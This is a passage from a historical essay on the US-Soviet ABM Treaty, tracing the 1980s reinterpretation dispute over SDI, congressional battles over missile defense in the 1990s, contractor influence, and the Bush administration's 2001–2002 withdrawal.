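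The fairest argument for reinterpretation was that the treaty should bind both sides equally. If the Soviets had never accepted the narrow interpretation, they could later test a space weapon and deny breaking any promise, while the Americans held back. "The Soviets did not bind themselves to the narrow view," Nitze told reporters in May 1987. By then Moscow was publicly insisting that the narrow interpretation was the only legal one. The United States could have sought a written commitment to it, which would have removed the danger, but the Pentagon opposed this because it would also have bound SDI.

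### From Reykjavik to the Senate vote

The question came up when Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986. They discussed very deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev wanted SDI confined to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* connected the talks' failure to the argument over interpretation.

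Afterward the Pentagon hardened its opposition to any new definition of what the treaty allowed. With *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy*, Ikle sent Weinberger a text arguing that such definitions would injure SDI, "probably fatally". The State Department preferred to negotiate thresholds, which for a laser would have depended on its power and the size of its optics. Testing would have been unrestricted below the threshold and subject to agreed limits above it. Weinberger did not want to haggle with the Soviets over "how many watts" a laser could have.

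On 17 December 1986 he asked Reagan to restructure SDI around the broad interpretation at once. At the February meeting Reagan liked the idea of doing it without an announcement. "Why should we go to Congress, just do it?" he asked. Frank Carlucci, the new national security adviser, answered that a surprised Congress could cut SDI's funding. Shultz also accepted the broad interpretation by then, but wanted several months to persuade Congress first. News of the discussion leaked within a week, and the staff told Reagan's advisers that it was now almost impossible to restructure the program quietly. Reagan ordered consultations with Congress and the allies, and Nunn gave his speeches a few weeks later.

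Sofaer sent Congress a further legal study in May 1987. Nunn's committee had meanwhile approved a defense bill with a restriction written by Nunn and Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat. The restriction would have let Congress block any missile defense test that the narrow interpretation did not permit. Reagan threatened to veto the bill. In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, McConnell told Senate colleagues that the Foreign Relations Committee had spent an entire session on the question and was sharply divided.

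In September the Senate backed the restriction by 58 to 38. The administration and Congress then settled on language that limited SDI funding to tests already planned, all of which fit the narrow interpretation. As Harbour noted, the compromise kept the connection to the treaty implicit. Reagan didn't have to sign a law declaring his interpretation wrong, and Congress got nearly everything it wanted.

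In May 1988, the Senate also attached a condition to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. The condition barred later presidents from reinterpreting the treaty in a way that contradicted what administration witnesses had told the Senate. Harbour expected the ABM dispute to make later treaties harder to approve, since senators would demand the negotiating record and write down more of their own understandings.

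President George H. W. Bush never formally gave up the broad interpretation, but the Clinton administration did in July 1993, when it told the Senate that it would follow the narrow one. The United States had run no tests that relied on the broad interpretation during the almost eight years of the dispute.

### Who wanted the new interpretation

In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, McFarlane (1985) told Reagan that the new interpretation "came to light" while officials were looking for the boundaries of SDI research. If so, the program's needs drove the legal change, as one would expect if the program's constituency was gradually weakening the treaty.

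The other records from 1985 don't fit that explanation well. Nitze told McFarlane on 7 October that the traditional interpretation allowed the whole five-year, $26 billion SDI plan, even if Congress fully funded it. He described the office of the secretary of defense as "strongly in favor" of claiming more freedom immediately. Irish reported that no SDI project would leave the research stage before the early 1990s. Reagan had also ordered Weinberger to report every quarter on what the narrow interpretation was costing the program. Several reports were due by February 1987, but Reagan had received none, even though Weinberger's staff were otherwise eager to make the case.

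Conviction explains the timing better. In 1982, a year before SDI existed, Perle told one congressional committee he was "sorry to say" that the treaty did not expire, and another that it had been a mistake. Hildreth (1987), in *The Reagan Administration Posture Toward the ABM Treaty*, collected those remarks and years of similar criticism from other officials. He found no firm evidence that the administration meant to leave the treaty soon, though it had laid the groundwork for doing so.

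Outside the government, the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* called the text ambiguous about new technologies in April 1985, six months before McFarlane did. Before Reagan met Gorbachev at Geneva that November, Weinberger wrote urging him not to accept any limit on SDI under the narrow interpretation. Irish thought the Pentagon had pushed the issue that autumn to keep Reagan from promising such a limit at the summit.

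By 1987 the program had more at stake in the dispute. Weinberger wanted to start deploying space-based interceptors in 1993 and said this required realistic tests. His example was Delta 181, an experiment in orbit planned for early 1988. An earlier flight had shown that a sensor could find a rocket inside its exhaust plume, and Weinberger wanted Delta 181 to try to hit one. According to the *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* in Foreign Relations of the United States, he complained that Delta 181 had been "redesigned to miss". A week earlier, he had called this "a silly way to test".

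The broad interpretation might not have allowed the test either. A laser is clearly a new kind of device, but the interceptor on Delta 181 was a missile. Nitze analyzed the problem in a second memorandum, sent to Shultz in March 1987. If the device counted as an ABM interceptor missile, Article II covered it and Article V banned testing it from space. If it was some other kind of missile, Article VI barred the United States from giving it the ability to stop strategic missiles.

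Pentagon lawyers hoped to exempt the interceptor from the treaty by arguing that its heat-seeking guidance used "other physical principles". But the United States already had a program for an infrared-guided interceptor in 1972, and nobody had claimed then that the treaty didn't cover it. Nitze also asked what would happen if the Soviets put new guidance on the interceptors around Moscow and declared them exempt. He wrote that common sense suggested the United States would not accept this.

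Sofaer had made much the same point to the White House in February, writing in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State* that many of the planned tests would be lawful only if the government could establish that its interceptors were not "missiles". In December 1987 the National Security Council staff ordered him to rule on the question by mid-January. Sofaer wrote in *Memorandum From the Legal Advisor of the Department of State* that the ruling was considered necessary to justify tests the Pentagon apparently wanted in its next budget. The Pentagon had spent two years defending an interpretation that suited lasers, but it hoped to deploy an interceptor first.

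The program office's role is less clear. General Abrahamson's organization had built a plan that complied with the narrow interpretation, and he attended neither of the February meetings, though Weinberger relied on Abrahamson's optimistic estimate that deployment could begin in 1993. Reagan's staff asked the Pentagon several times which tests the narrow interpretation was delaying, and got only "fairly general answers". The request came from Weinberger and his policy officials, and the minutes don't show whether the SDI managers had any part in it.

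Neither set of minutes mentions a company or a contract. This is only limited evidence that contractors played no part, because a firm that wanted a new interpretation would have spoken to the Pentagon, and its reasons might never have reached the Situation Room. There are also no minutes of the meetings of 4 and 11 October 1985. The Foreign Relations of the United States volume *SDI and Strategic Modernization* reports that only handwritten notes were found. Still, officials who had opposed the treaty before SDI began did not need a contractor to suggest reinterpreting it.

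The wish to protect the program did influence the argument from inside the government. Reagan's staff told him in February 1987 that unless they could "institutionalize" SDI, the next Congress or president might kill it. Weinberger said the program could lose its funding because of bad tests. Edward Rowny, another arms control adviser, thought SDI was "approaching critical mass" and that Reagan should announce the change. Like contractors, these men wanted the program to last, but they saw it as a matter of national security, and none is known to have had money at stake.

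### How Congress funded SDI and defended the treaty

Weinberger's opponents in the administration also said they were protecting SDI. Shultz, Carlucci and Adelman thought, with good reason, that a sudden change would provoke cuts. Will Ball, who handled relations with Congress, warned that support for SDI's budget already rested on "very thin margins". Existing law seemed to limit the money to tests that fit the narrow interpretation, so Shultz told Weinberger to check whether he could legally spend it on anything else.

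Congress could fund SDI and still uphold the treaty, because the narrow interpretation permitted the research that made up nearly all of the program's work at the time. Members could vote for billions of dollars in contracts and also forbid a kind of test that the Pentagon had barely begun to plan. A senator with an SDI laboratory or factory at home had much more reason to worry about the size of the budget than about Levin and Nunn's restriction. If the parochial hypothesis is right, senators whose only interest was local work should have put up little resistance to the restriction, at least until production contracts came closer.

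Many senators also had a reason to resist that did not depend on their view of missile defense, so even a supporter of SDI could object. If the president could adopt an interpretation that his predecessor's witnesses had denied, the Senate's approval of a treaty meant much less. Sofaer had predicted that a hasty switch to his theory would meet "a bipartisan defense of institutional prerogatives".

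The restriction did hurt the program. In May 1988 a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote that no force acting on SDI was "more damaging or more insidious" than the argument over the two interpretations. Companies hoping to build space weapons had reason to agree, since Congress had refused to fund the tests that would lead to production orders. But the Pentagon's plan for early deployment was already stalling over its cost and design, and SDI's research contracts continued.

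## Congress turns toward national missile defense, 1991–2000

While officials were still arguing about lasers in orbit, Iraq gave Congress a simpler reason to want missile defenses. During the Gulf War of early 1991, Iraqi forces fired dozens of Scuds, short-range missiles of Soviet design, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. In February one hit an American barracks and killed more than two dozen soldiers. The Army had sent Patriot, an anti-aircraft missile, to stop the Scuds. It hit few of them, if any, by the independent assessments cited by Cirincione (1997), in *Why the Right Lost the Missile Defense Debate*. (Joseph Cirincione, of the Carnegie Endowment, was a prominent critic of national missile defense.)

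Over the next eight years, while the ABM Treaty remained in force, Congress went from ordering a small defense that the treaty permitted to declaring a policy that the treaty forbade.

### The Missile Defense Act of 1991

In the Missile Defense Act of 1991, Congress told the Pentagon to deploy 100 interceptors at a single site by 1996 to stop accidental launches and small attacks. The treaty allowed no more than 100 interceptors at one site. But Congress also set a larger goal, "a highly effective defense of the United States" against limited strikes, and encouraged negotiations to permit more sites, more use of sensors in space and freer testing. *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense*, a history from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes these provisions.

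One site could not meet the larger goal. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation noted that even the best ground-based interceptors then in development, if based at Grand Forks, would leave the coasts, the southern states, Alaska and Hawaii exposed. In *Removing the ABM Treaty Obstacle to U.S. and Soviet Defenses Against Missiles*, Spring (1991) proposed that the two governments agree on eight sites, 1,000 interceptors in orbit and an expiration date at the end of 1999. He had some reason for optimism, because on 5 October Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had said he would consider American proposals for non-nuclear defenses.

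The Soviet Union broke up that December. In 1993 the Clinton administration cut the budget for defending American territory by more than half and put theater defenses first. The 1996 deadline passed with nothing deployed.

### Why a short-range defense can break a long-range treaty

The leading theater program was the Army's Theater High-Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), with Lockheed Martin as prime contractor. THAAD was a mobile system whose interceptor would destroy missiles by colliding with them. The Army wanted it to intercept missiles with ranges of up to about 3,000 kilometers.

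The treaty did not limit theater defenses as such, but Article VI barred each side from giving them the ability to counter strategic missiles. The difference between the two kinds of target is not always large. The longest-range theater missiles reach about five kilometers a second, compared with one or two for a Scud and about seven for an intercontinental missile.

If a warhead from one of the fastest theater missiles travels at 5 kilometers a second and one from an intercontinental missile at 7, a radar that first detects them 500 kilometers away gives 100 seconds of warning against the first and about 71 against the second. In that time, an interceptor averaging 2.5 kilometers a second could travel 250 kilometers against the theater missile and about 180 against the intercontinental one. By this crude measure, a defense built for the theater missile would still protect about half as much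 area against the intercontinental one. The real figure would be lower because the interceptor needs time to launch and the faster warhead is harder to hit, but earlier detection by satellites or a faster interceptor could raise it. With enough interceptors in the right places, a theater defense might cover much of a country.

Article V banned mobile ABM systems outright, so if the government classified THAAD as one, the United States could not even test it. In *Twixt Scilla and Charybdis*, Faggioli (1996), an Army colonel, recalled that in 1972 the Americans had worried that Soviet anti-aircraft missiles could also intercept ballistic missiles. A Soviet negotiator had answered that an automatic rifle might occasionally bring down an airplane, but that did not make it an anti-aircraft weapon. By the 1990s the Americans were making much the same argument for THAAD.

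President Clinton proposed judging a system by its "demonstrated capability", meaning what it had done in tests rather than what it might do in theory. Lisbeth Gronlund and other arms control specialists objected that this would undermine the core of the treaty. Faggioli replied that any ability to stop strategic missiles would be "marginal, technical, theoretical". The other side could at least hope to observe tests. But the critics were right that a country preparing for the worst would also count the untested ability, as McNamara had in the 1960s.

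### The demarcation agreements

Clinton and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, settled the main terms at Helsinki in March 1997, and five governments signed the agreements that September. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Americans wanted to keep the treaty from limiting their advanced theater systems, while the Russians feared that the United States would use those systems against Russian strategic missiles. The agreements drew the line between theater and strategic defenses based on the interceptor's speed.

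| | Interceptors up to 3 km per second | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest target allowed in tests | 5 km per second | 5 km per second |
| Longest target range allowed in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Basing | Land, sea or air | Not in space |
| Does it comply with the treaty? | Yes, if tests stay within the limits | Each country judges its own system |

The test limits kept both countries from testing interceptors against anything as fast as an intercontinental missile, but did not limit how many interceptors a country could build. The State Department's *First Agreed Statement of September 26, 1997, Relating to the ABM Treaty* (1997) also notes that the slower systems could use satellites to find their targets, and that American reviewers had judged THAAD, the improved Patriot and one Navy system compliant.

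Russia's main gain was the ban on theater interceptors in space, which the presidents had accepted at Helsinki in a statement printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997). Russia had reason to want more, because a Heritage Foundation team had recommended putting 650 interceptors on 22 Navy cruisers, officially as a theater system. In *Defending America* (1996), the team said these ships could protect all fifty states from a limited strike if nobody held back the technology.

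THAAD's development did change what the United States sought under the ABM Treaty, but it is less clear that the program's constituency caused the change. Soldiers had died in the barracks attack, the American commander in South Korea wanted THAAD sooner, and both parties in Congress supported theater defense. Lockheed Martin had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the available accounts do not describe the company asking for a new line between theater and strategic defenses.

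Some in Congress thought the agreements allowed too much defense. Others thought American officials would weaken their own systems to avoid arguments with Moscow. Clinton said he would send the agreements to the Senate once the Russian parliament approved START II, a 1993 treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces. The parliament did so in April 2000, but Clinton left office without submitting the agreements, and they never took effect.

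### Did the treaty end with the Soviet Union?

Clinton's delay also kept from the Senate a memorandum naming Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. Some opponents of the treaty argued that it had lapsed because the Soviet Union, one of its two parties, no longer existed, and that the United States was therefore free to build any missile defenses it chose.

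The location of former Soviet equipment supported their argument. The treaty required each party to place early-warning radars on the edge of its own territory and barred it from transferring ABM components to other countries. After 1991, former Soviet radars stood in Ukraine, Latvia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, and the interceptor test range was also in Kazakhstan. If Russia alone replaced the Soviet Union, part of its ABM equipment would be in foreign countries. If four countries replaced it, they would share a single ABM site, and the United States would have to negotiate with four governments to change the treaty. Many senators considered the four-country arrangement a new agreement that needed their consent. The administration disagreed, but the Senate made its approval of another treaty conditional on the administration's promise to submit the memorandum.

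Missile defense supporters' argument that the ABM Treaty had lapsed with the Soviet Union was hard to reconcile with the treatment of other arms treaties. In 1992 all the former Soviet republics except the Baltic states agreed to take on Soviet treaty obligations, and the United States kept several other arms treaties in force by accepting some of those republics as successors. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate did not ask to review the arrangements for two of those treaties.

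The advocates were also inconsistent in arguing that the treaty had already ended. In November 1991 Spring wanted Russia to be able to take over Soviet treaty obligations if the central government fell. In 1996 the Heritage Foundation team urged Congress to consider withdrawing under Article XV, which would be unnecessary if the treaty had ended. The advocates may have believed their theory, but it was also a way to end the treaty without a president giving notice.

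### The Contract with America and the 1996 bill

In 1994 House Republicans ran on the Contract with America, a list of promised legislation. National missile defense was the only weapons program in it. Newt Gingrich and Dick Armey, who led the effort, added it at the urging of Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan Pentagon official who ran the advocacy group Center for Security Policy. The Republicans won the House that November.

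The next year Congress passed a defense bill that required a system covering all fifty states by 2003. Clinton vetoed the bill on 28 December 1995, saying that such a system would probably need several sites and so conflict with the treaty. The Heritage Foundation team thought Congress had confined itself to treaty-compliant systems. Clinton's view was more convincing, since Spring had already explained why one site could not cover the country. Congress failed to override the veto and dropped the requirement.

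The Heritage team included two former directors of the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization. It argued that the United States could not stop even one long-range missile, whether fired deliberately or by accident, and that mutual vulnerability no longer made sense when more countries were acquiring nuclear weapons.

The team advised Congress to give up ground-based national defenses and put interceptors on ships and then in space, though Article V forbade both. Companies would have profited from those weapons too, but a group speaking for existing contractors would probably not have told Congress to abandon the main national system those contractors were working on.

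In March 1996 Gingrich and Senator Bob Dole, who was running for president, introduced the Defend America Act, again with a 2003 deadline. They expected a veto and wanted one as a campaign issue. A House staff memorandum that Cirincione quotes also reported that Gaffney was "very upset about any reference to amending" the treaty, because he felt such references gave it legitimacy.

The sponsors first estimated the cost at $4 billion to $5 billion by the end of the decade. In May the Congressional Budget Office estimated that deployment could cost up to $60 billion, and in July it put the total over twenty years, including operations, at up to $116 billion. New Republican members who had come to Washington to cut the deficit refused to support the bill, and their leaders withdrew it before a vote.

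Contractors would have received most of that $60 billion, so the bill failed just when it looked most valuable to them. The military didn't help the bill either. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to spend no more than $500 million a year on national missile defense, to save money for other weapons. Their chairman, General John Shalikashvili, warned that the bill could lead Russia to keep hundreds or thousands more warheads. Congress still raised that year's missile defense budget by $855 million, which shows that research money was much easier to get than a commitment to deploy.

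### What the companies did

The Center for Security Policy is the best-documented link between contractors and the campaign for deployment. In *Tangled Web 2005*, Hartung, Berrigan and colleagues (2005) counted just over $2.1 million in corporate donations to the center from July 1988 to September 1998, roughly a quarter of its funding. The donors included Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and TRW, and two Lockheed Martin executives sat on the center's advisory board. Hartung, a critic of missile defense, had been counting its contracts since the 1980s, and he argues against the program in the report, but the donations are a matter of record that the center's supporters could have disputed.

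The companies therefore helped fund a group that openly wanted to end the treaty, giving an average of about $200,000 a year. The money probably brought Gaffney's campaign more attention, but he would have opposed the treaty without it. He had worked for Richard Perle, who opposed the treaty before SDI existed, and the center's other donors included the conservative philanthropist Richard Mellon Scaife and High Frontier's old backer Joseph Coors.

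The companies spent far more on direct lobbying. In a paper for the *Seventh ISODARCO-Beijing Seminar on Arms Control*, Paldy (2000) put the figure at about $35 million for 1997 and 1998, and reported that Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and TRW received about 60% of missile defense contracts in fiscal 1998 and 1999. He described the $35 million as spending to promote national missile defense, but it probably includes lobbying on other subjects, since these firms also sold aircraft, satellites and many other weapons. Paldy thought the effect on policy was difficult to measure.

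The companies' stake grew as the program moved closer to production. Clinton's 1996 compromise, called "3+3", allowed three years to develop a national system and three more to deploy it if the threat justified it. In 1998 the Pentagon chose Boeing to lead the work. Cirincione (1998) warned that once factories began "bending metal", subcontractors, unions and chambers of commerce would join the program's supporters. General Lester Lyles, who ran the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, told senators that spring that it was "very difficult" to keep the contractor focused on testing instead of buying hardware.

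Some veterans of the missile defense program wanted to slow it down. A Pentagon panel under a retired general, Larry Welch, included a former manager of the Army's missile defense program and a former head of its space and missile defense command. The panel found that interceptors designed to collide with their targets had succeeded in only four of 17 tests since 1982. By May 1998, THAAD had missed in all five of its attempts. The panel called the current schedules a "rush to failure" and thought political pressure for early deployment was hurting the program.

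### The Rumsfeld Commission

The campaign's other obstacle was the official estimate of the threat. In 1995 American intelligence agencies judged that no country other than the major nuclear powers would have a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states or Canada within 15 years. Republicans accused the administration of shaping the estimate to suit its policy. A review panel led by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, found no sign of that and thought the technical case for the estimate was even stronger than the agencies had said.

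Congress then created a second panel, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, a former secretary of defense who had given money to Gaffney's center and would later hold the post again. Republican leaders chose most of the members. In July 1998 the panel reported that a country like North Korea, with enough foreign help, could have a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to build one, and that the United States might get little warning.

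Hartung and colleagues trace the five-year figure to two Lockheed Martin engineers, who briefed the commission on how a country with Scud technology could build an intercontinental missile. Their briefing is the closest any company came to shaping the public case for deployment. It is unclear whether Lockheed Martin offered it or the commission asked for it. The engineers knew a great deal about rockets, but their company would profit if Congress believed them, and the commission could have relied more on experts without that interest.

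The commission's defenders could fairly point out that its report was unanimous and that the signers included Barry Blechman, a former Carter administration official, and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long criticized missile defense. It's hard to believe that a contractor's briefing fooled Garwin. He did object to how others used the report. The Nation's *Star Wars II*, which Hartung wrote with Michelle Ciarrocca, quotes him as "alarmed" that people saw the report as support for a national missile defense.

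Independent evidence also supported the warning about surprises. Even Cirincione, writing before the report appeared, noted that North Korea had reportedly fielded a 1,000-kilometer missile after a single test and that Pakistan had surprised everyone with a longer-range missile that April.

Much of the disagreement arose because the intelligence agencies and the commission were answering different questions. The agencies had estimated what countries were likely to do, given their money and politics, while the commission estimated how quickly a determined country with outside help could build an intercontinental missile. North Korea did not test one until 2017, so the 1995 estimate was closer on timing. That does not refute the commission, which counted its five years from a country's decision to build a missile, a decision outsiders might not be able to see. But Congress was deciding whether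 to start building a defense right away, so the likely date mattered at least as much as the earliest possible one.

On 31 August 1998, weeks after the report, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan, apparently to put a satellite in orbit. The attempt failed, but the rocket had more stages than most people expected, which made the commission look prescient.

### The National Missile Defense Act of 1999

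Congress did not pass a law immediately after the launch. In 1998, 41 Democrats opposed a bill by Senator Thad Cochran of Mississippi to make deployment national policy, and it repeatedly fell one vote short of the 60 it needed to reach the floor. In January 1999 the administration moved toward the Republicans. It proposed $6.6 billion for buying missile defense equipment and set a target date of 2005. Secretary of Defense William Cohen also said the United States might leave the treaty if it could not get the changes it needed.

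Several Democrats then stopped blocking the bill. They were weighing the commission's report, the North Korean launch, and a coming election in which nobody wanted to look weak on defense. Rumsfeld gave about 250 House members a 90-minute briefing before their vote. In March, all but a handful of senators voted for Cochran's bill, and the House passed its own version by a wide margin. Clinton signed the final act in July.

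The act made it American policy to deploy a defense of the national territory against limited attack "as soon as is technologically possible". Article I of the treaty forbade any defense of the national territory. Unlike the bill Clinton had vetoed, the act set no deadline, and Democrats had added language about cost and arms reductions. Supporters called it a commitment to deploy, but Clinton said he would still weigh cost, technology and arms control before deciding. Because the act did not yet require anything to be built, the United States could adopt this policy and remain in the treaty.

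### Clinton's deferral

The administration planned to start with 20 interceptors in Alaska and expand to 100, with a new radar on Shemya, an island near the western end of the Aleutians. A later phase would have added a second site in North Dakota and brought the total to 250 interceptors. Even the first phase required changes to the treaty, which did not allow the United States an ABM site in Alaska or a separate radar at Shemya.

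Paldy suggested that nobody dared propose a system that left out Alaska, because its Republican senators were so powerful. That may have mattered, but there was also a military reason. Interceptors in North Dakota would have protected the continental states better but left parts of Alaska and Hawaii uncovered, and by then both parties had promised to defend all fifty states.

Critics thought the whole plan was about the 2000 election, in which Vice President Al Gore was running. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists said its purpose was "to defend Al Gore from Republicans". Clinton told the new Russian president, Vladimir Putin, that this suspicion was wrong and that the United States had a real strategic problem. Putin did not agree to change the treaty, and said that if the United States left it, Russia would treat the two countries' other arms agreements as void.

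The tests gave Clinton little help in deciding whether to deploy the system. The interceptor hit its target in October 1999 but missed in January 2000. In the third test, on 8 July, the kill vehicle (the part that collides with the warhead) failed to separate from its rocket because of a fault in an ordinary piece of electronics. In September Clinton left the decision to his successor. This meant he didn't have to settle how much concrete the United States could pour on Shemya before it broke the treaty, a question his lawyers had been trying to answer.

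## The withdrawal of 2001–2002 and its beneficiaries

By the time Clinton left the deployment decision to his successor, candidate George W. Bush had promised to offer Russia whatever treaty amendments an effective missile defense would need. The Arms Control Association reported that he had also pledged to withdraw if Moscow would not agree to changes. Bush took office in January 2001 and gave notice of withdrawal that December.

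The program constituency had never been so close to the officials deciding on the treaty. Weapons contractors had strongly favored Bush in the election, and some of their former executives held senior jobs in his government. If contractors caused the withdrawal, the evidence should be easier to find here than in any earlier episode.

### What "moving beyond" the treaty meant

Robert Joseph handled the treaty on the National Security Council staff. *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* (Haislmaier and Holmes 2013) records how he and several colleagues described their work at a Heritage Foundation event ten years after the exit. The speakers had come to celebrate the withdrawal, and one of them, John Rood, who had worked under Joseph, was by then Raytheon's vice president for business development. Their accounts are a good source on who argued for what, but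 a less reliable one on why.

Joseph wanted to act before the departments could organize resistance. Within days of the inauguration, the White House issued new talking points describing the treaty as a relic of the Cold War. Under Clinton, the official phrase had been "cornerstone of strategic stability". By mid-February, Bush had signed guidance that made defense against a small missile attack central to American strategy. The Senate had not yet confirmed most of the officials who might have objected or helped, so the White House staff had unusual freedom to act.

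In a speech in May, Bush said the United States needed to "move beyond" the treaty. He did not repeat his campaign pledge to withdraw if Russia refused to amend it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bush Pushes New Strategic Framework, Missile Defenses*. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the replacement "might be a framework, might be another treaty". Rood joined the staff around then and asked Joseph what "move beyond" meant. Joseph said they still had to define it. It could cover amendment, a phased withdrawal or the complete withdrawal that Rood favored.

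Powell wanted to amend the treaty only as much as the next tests required, and as late as possible. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, asked for a paper on the amendments that a missile defense program would need. Rood and Joseph worried that Powell was persuading her. Rood went through the treaty article by article and changed as few words as he could, but this mostly meant replacing "prohibited" with "permitted", which reversed the treaty's meaning. To Rood's knowledge, Rice never spoke of amending the treaty again.

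The paper showed only that small edits could not make the treaty permit a national defense with mobile parts and foreign bases, which was less than Rood thought it proved. But Powell's question was whether the next few years of testing could go ahead under an understanding with Moscow. At a press conference on the day of the notice, transcribed in the Arms Control Association's *ABM Treaty Withdrawal*, critics said Bush had passed up chances to reach such an understanding. Rood had a reasonable answer. Clinton had proposed amending the treaty in phases, and the Russians saw little point in accepting one set of changes only to face demands for the next.

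### A test site in Alaska and a radar at sea

The administration asked Congress for nearly $8.3 billion for missile defense in fiscal 2002. In July 2001 it announced that its programs would conflict with the treaty "in months, not years" (Boese, *Democrats Withdraw Missile Defense Restrictions*). Critics doubted that either of the two projects behind the conflict was urgent.

The Pentagon planned to build five interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska. The treaty allowed new test sites, though State Department officials were unsure whether the United States needed Russia's approval or only had to notify it. The treaty did not allow a working defense in Alaska. The Pentagon called the silos part of a "test bed" but added that they could serve as an emergency defense by 2004. At a December press conference, Lisbeth Gronlund of the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that the Pentagon could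 not fire test interceptors from Fort Greely because launches from the inland site would be unsafe. Officials answered that they could at least find out whether the fuel held up in the cold. Gronlund thought it odd to build five silos before knowing that, and noted that 2004 was an election year.

The other project involved the radar on the Navy's Aegis ships, which the Navy used against aircraft and hoped to use against short-range missiles. Article VI barred the United States from testing such a radar "in an ABM mode". On 24 October 2001, an Aegis ship was supposed to track a long-range target missile and its interceptor, and a second radar at Vandenberg Air Force Base was supposed to track the target, but neither did. In a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld said that the treaty was ambiguous about such tests and that he did not want a debate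 over them. He had long warned that testing would "bump up against" the treaty, and on 25 October he said that this had "now happened", according to the Arms Control Association.

The delayed test was weak evidence that the treaty was holding up the program. In an excerpt published by the Carnegie Endowment (2001), a reporter asked Rumsfeld whether he had known that the delay was for technical reasons unrelated to the treaty. Gronlund cited a 1998 Pentagon study that found the ship's radar lacked the range to support a national defense. After the withdrawal, the Pentagon used the radar in its next two tests against long-range targets, but only to observe. An official said in 2003 that its data could help an interceptor aim. The tests therefore had some technical value, but not enough to explain the hurry to withdraw.

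Rood's recollections help explain the hurry. Powell persuaded the administration to brief General Yuri Baluyevsky, the deputy chief of the Russian general staff, in the hope that Russia would accept the planned tests as consistent with the treaty. Baluyevsky replied that they would clearly violate it. Rood recalled that he was right, and that the violation was "the very point of the activity". Officials who wanted to leave the treaty needed the program to conflict with it, and the test schedule created that conflict. No available account describes a contractor asking for the radar tests.

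### The Senate's restriction and 11 September

Carl Levin of Michigan, who had helped write the 1987 restriction on SDI tests, tried the same approach again as chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. On 7 September 2001 his committee approved a defense bill that moved $1.3 billion from missile defense to other programs and barred spending on activities "inconsistent" with the treaty. To conduct a forbidden test, the president would have to certify that the test was in the national interest, and Congress would then have 30 days to vote on paying for it. Levin said the rule would apply even if the United States withdrew.

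The committee vote was 13 to 12, strictly along party lines. In 1987, Reagan's reinterpretation of the treaty had also threatened the Senate's say over treaties. Bush was proposing to use an exit clause that the Senate had approved in 1972, so senators had less reason for resentment.

Four days after the committee's vote, terrorists attacked New York and Washington. Tom Daschle, the Senate Democratic leader, and Levin decided to drop the restriction to avoid a public fight with the president, the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported. Levin moved it into a separate bill, to be debated at a better time. On 21 September the Senate also restored the $1.3 billion and gave Bush the option of spending it on counterterrorism. In the House, two Democrats had wanted to cut $918 million, mostly from Fort Greely. They settled for a cut of $400 million, largely from a space-based laser and a sea-based interceptor.

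Congressional aides told Boese that both sides thought the attacks had proved them right. Supporters of missile defense said the country had to prepare for every kind of attack, and critics replied that the terrorists had not needed a missile. One House aide thought the most important factor was that nobody wanted to oppose the president. This reluctance explains the retreat better than contracts do, since the same companies were already lobbying the same senators on 7 September, before the attacks.

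The lost restriction might not have saved the treaty. It limited spending without preventing Bush from giving notice of withdrawal, and it still had to pass a Republican House and survive a possible veto. But it would have made the Senate debate the treaty in public that autumn, when half the members were already skeptical, and Bush might have had to offer something in return.

### The notice and the lawsuit

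Bush and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in November without reaching agreement on the treaty. Joseph recalled that Powell was still publicly arguing that month for telling Moscow about the tests and staying in the treaty. Joseph Cirincione, who had opposed national missile defense throughout the 1990s, called the talks with Russia "phony negotiations", and little in Joseph's or Rood's account contradicts him.

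Some of Bush's advisers believed no notice of withdrawal was necessary. Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's policy chief, had argued as a private lawyer that the treaty lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved, and had brought a lawsuit on that basis for about forty members of Congress. Rumsfeld told him early on that the president would not rely on that argument. On 13 December 2001, Bush gave notice of withdrawal under Article XV.

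The State Department sent the notice to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, although the memorandum naming those four as successors had never taken effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002) reprints the notice, which cited two kinds of "extraordinary events". First, states and other groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and some had "recently" shown they were prepared to use them against the United States. Second, a number of countries were developing long-range missiles. The second reason was much more relevant to the treaty's subject, since no terrorist group had a missile that an ABM system could stop, but Article XV let each party decide for itself which events qualified.

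Senior Democrats criticized the notice, and Levin warned that Russia might leave other agreements (Dannheisser 2001, *Senior Senate Democrats Criticize Bush ABM Treaty Withdrawal*). They then had six months to act and did very little. Senator Russ Feingold of Wisconsin tried to open a debate in early June 2002 and failed. He also wanted to sue but was refused permission (The Nation, *Denied Permission to Sue, Feingold Still Pushes ABM Treaty Fight*). When the treaty ended on 13 June, one senator, Jack Reed of Rhode Island, spoke about it on the floor.

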